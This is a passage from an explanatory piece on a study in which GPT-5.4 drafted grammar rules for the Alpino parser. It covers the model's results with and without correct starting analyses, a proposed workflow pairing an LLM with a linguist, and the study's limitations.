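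Covering several constructions at once was harder. When GPT-5.4 had to write one grammar for three sentences, none of its ten grammars produced an excellent analysis. When it started from the correct analyses, six of the ten were good. A full grammar has to cover thousands of constructions, and much of the work on Alpino went into finding where existing rules failed.

GPT-5.4 did best when it started from a correct analysis, which an expert has to supply or check. Lam therefore suggests that an LLM could draft an analysis, a linguist could correct it, and the LLM could then draft the rules. The study did not measure working hours, so it can't show how much labour this would save. It also gave the models only one attempt at each grammar. A human grammar writer would run the parser, look at the errors and revise the rules. An LLM could do the same if its developers connected it to the parser,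 much as the robot system sent error messages back to Llama 3.
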